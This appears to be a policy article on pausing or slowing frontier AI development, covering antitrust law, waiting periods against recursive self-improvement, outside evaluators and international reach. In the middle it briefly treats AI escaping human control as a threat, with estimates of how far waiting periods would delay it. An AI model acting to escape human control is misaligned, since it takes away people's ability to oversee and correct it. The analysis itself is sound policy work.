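The result is theoretical, and other assumptions give different results. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the United States and China as players who each want to move first, and tries to explain why both are speeding up despite acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. No frontier developer has made a long, verified pause that could test either model.

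### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

If developers worry that competitors will carry on, the natural answer is to stop together. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

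The policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed one way to do this, which Felstead summarises:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others.
3. The others stop work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

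In the United States, a joint pause by competing AI developers could break competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. They might treat a joint pause this way because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

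Safety may not be a good enough defence if AI companies face a US antitrust case for agreeing to pause development. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused.

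The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, but they are unlikely to all pause. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A common auditor that contracts with each company separately is easier to defend legally, though one company's failed test would still halt work at another. Penalties and inspections make a pause more reliable, but they also help to prove that the companies had an agreement.

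Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would accept a joint pause. The two agencies have already opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors. A law that required developers to stop at certain levels of capability would solve the antitrust problem more cleanly, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. In June, Felstead considered this the least likely solution in the near term.

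### What Amodei wants the law to require

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development more broadly. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

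The most specific speed limit is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could then extend the wait substantially. The company could presumably still sell the new model during this time, so it would lose less business to competitors than in a full pause.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) suggests that the gap between 14 days and 60–90 days reflects commercial pressure. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It says the delay freed staff to work on security and helped them fix more than 18,000 issues. The company can slow down a little without waiting for others, though it will no longer promise to stop.

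Häggström calculated that the 14-day waits would delay AI's escape from human control by only 84 days, if escape were six generations away and no progress happened during the waits. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits for six generations, because researchers would keep working during the waits, with older models to help them.

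A waiting period can work only if outsiders can check it. Anthropic has given evaluators from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants every frontier developer to do the same. Such evaluators could see whether a company was using a new model in its research, which would be hard to tell from outside. They could also help competitors believe a commitment to slow down, which is a condition in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

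Such a law may be politically easier to pass than it was in June. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have supported AI legislation. President Trump may still oppose it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's own proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

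### Whether a US law would reach developers abroad

A US law would bind companies that develop AI in the United States. It could also require foreign companies to meet the same conditions before selling their models there, much as the EU's border charge applies to imported steel. But it could not directly stop a Chinese company from training a model for customers in China, and it would do little to stop people from downloading open-weight models from foreign developers.

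If the law slowed only US developers, it could erase their lead. The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Two 90-day waits add up to about six months, although the lead would shrink by less if US developers kept making progress during them. Foreign developers that distil US models would also have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

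Amodei combines his speed limits with chip export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, and with talks between the US and Chinese governments. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A joint limit on development would require much more trust, because each side would need to know what the other was training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the verified slowdown that Anthropic described in June an extremely complex form of arms control.

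Such an agreement might still be worth having if it covered only part of the world. Carbon markets have reduced total emissions despite some leakage. But partial coverage is less reassuring in AI, because a single developer outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe.

### What carries over from other industries

When firms exit together, less of their activity passes to other operators than when they exit separately. This is probably true of AI as well, because only a few companies can train frontier models and an agreement between them would cover most frontier development. The banks that restricted coal lending had a similar advantage.

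A developer that leaves must also decide what to do with its assets. If it sells its chips and model weights to a competitor, it is doing much the same as an oil company that sells its wells. It could instead delete the weights or put them under independent control. It could also write restrictions into any sale, as Lundbeck did when it sold its sedative to Akorn. It cannot stop its researchers from joining a competitor, though it could pay some of them to keep working on safety.

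A firm's lobbying is again a useful test of its sincerity. Amodei's support for a mandatory waiting period is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere. That support would be more persuasive if Anthropic voluntarily observed more of the waiting period itself. Britain found it easier to demand treaties against the slave trade after its own ships had left the trade.

The break-even leakage rate does not apply well to frontier AI development. It works for oil because the total harm is the sum of the harm from each barrel. In a race to build powerful AI, ten careful developers cannot offset one disaster, and a delay may matter even if all the work eventually continues elsewhere. Estimating the chance that a careless developer leads, and the value of extra time, is more useful.

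AI developers' incentives also differ from those of an oil company that buys a field. An AI developer might expect a catastrophe to destroy its own company, whereas an oil company does not usually expect that from its flaring. The AI developer therefore has a selfish reason to welcome a slower race.

The evidence is also much weaker than in the industrial cases. Researchers have followed hundreds of factory sales and thousands of oil wells, but no frontier developer has left or paused for long. Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of how competitors respond, but six weeks is probably too short to separate their response from ordinary changes in their plans. Researchers would learn more from a longer pause, especially if the company announced it in advance and let outsiders verify it.
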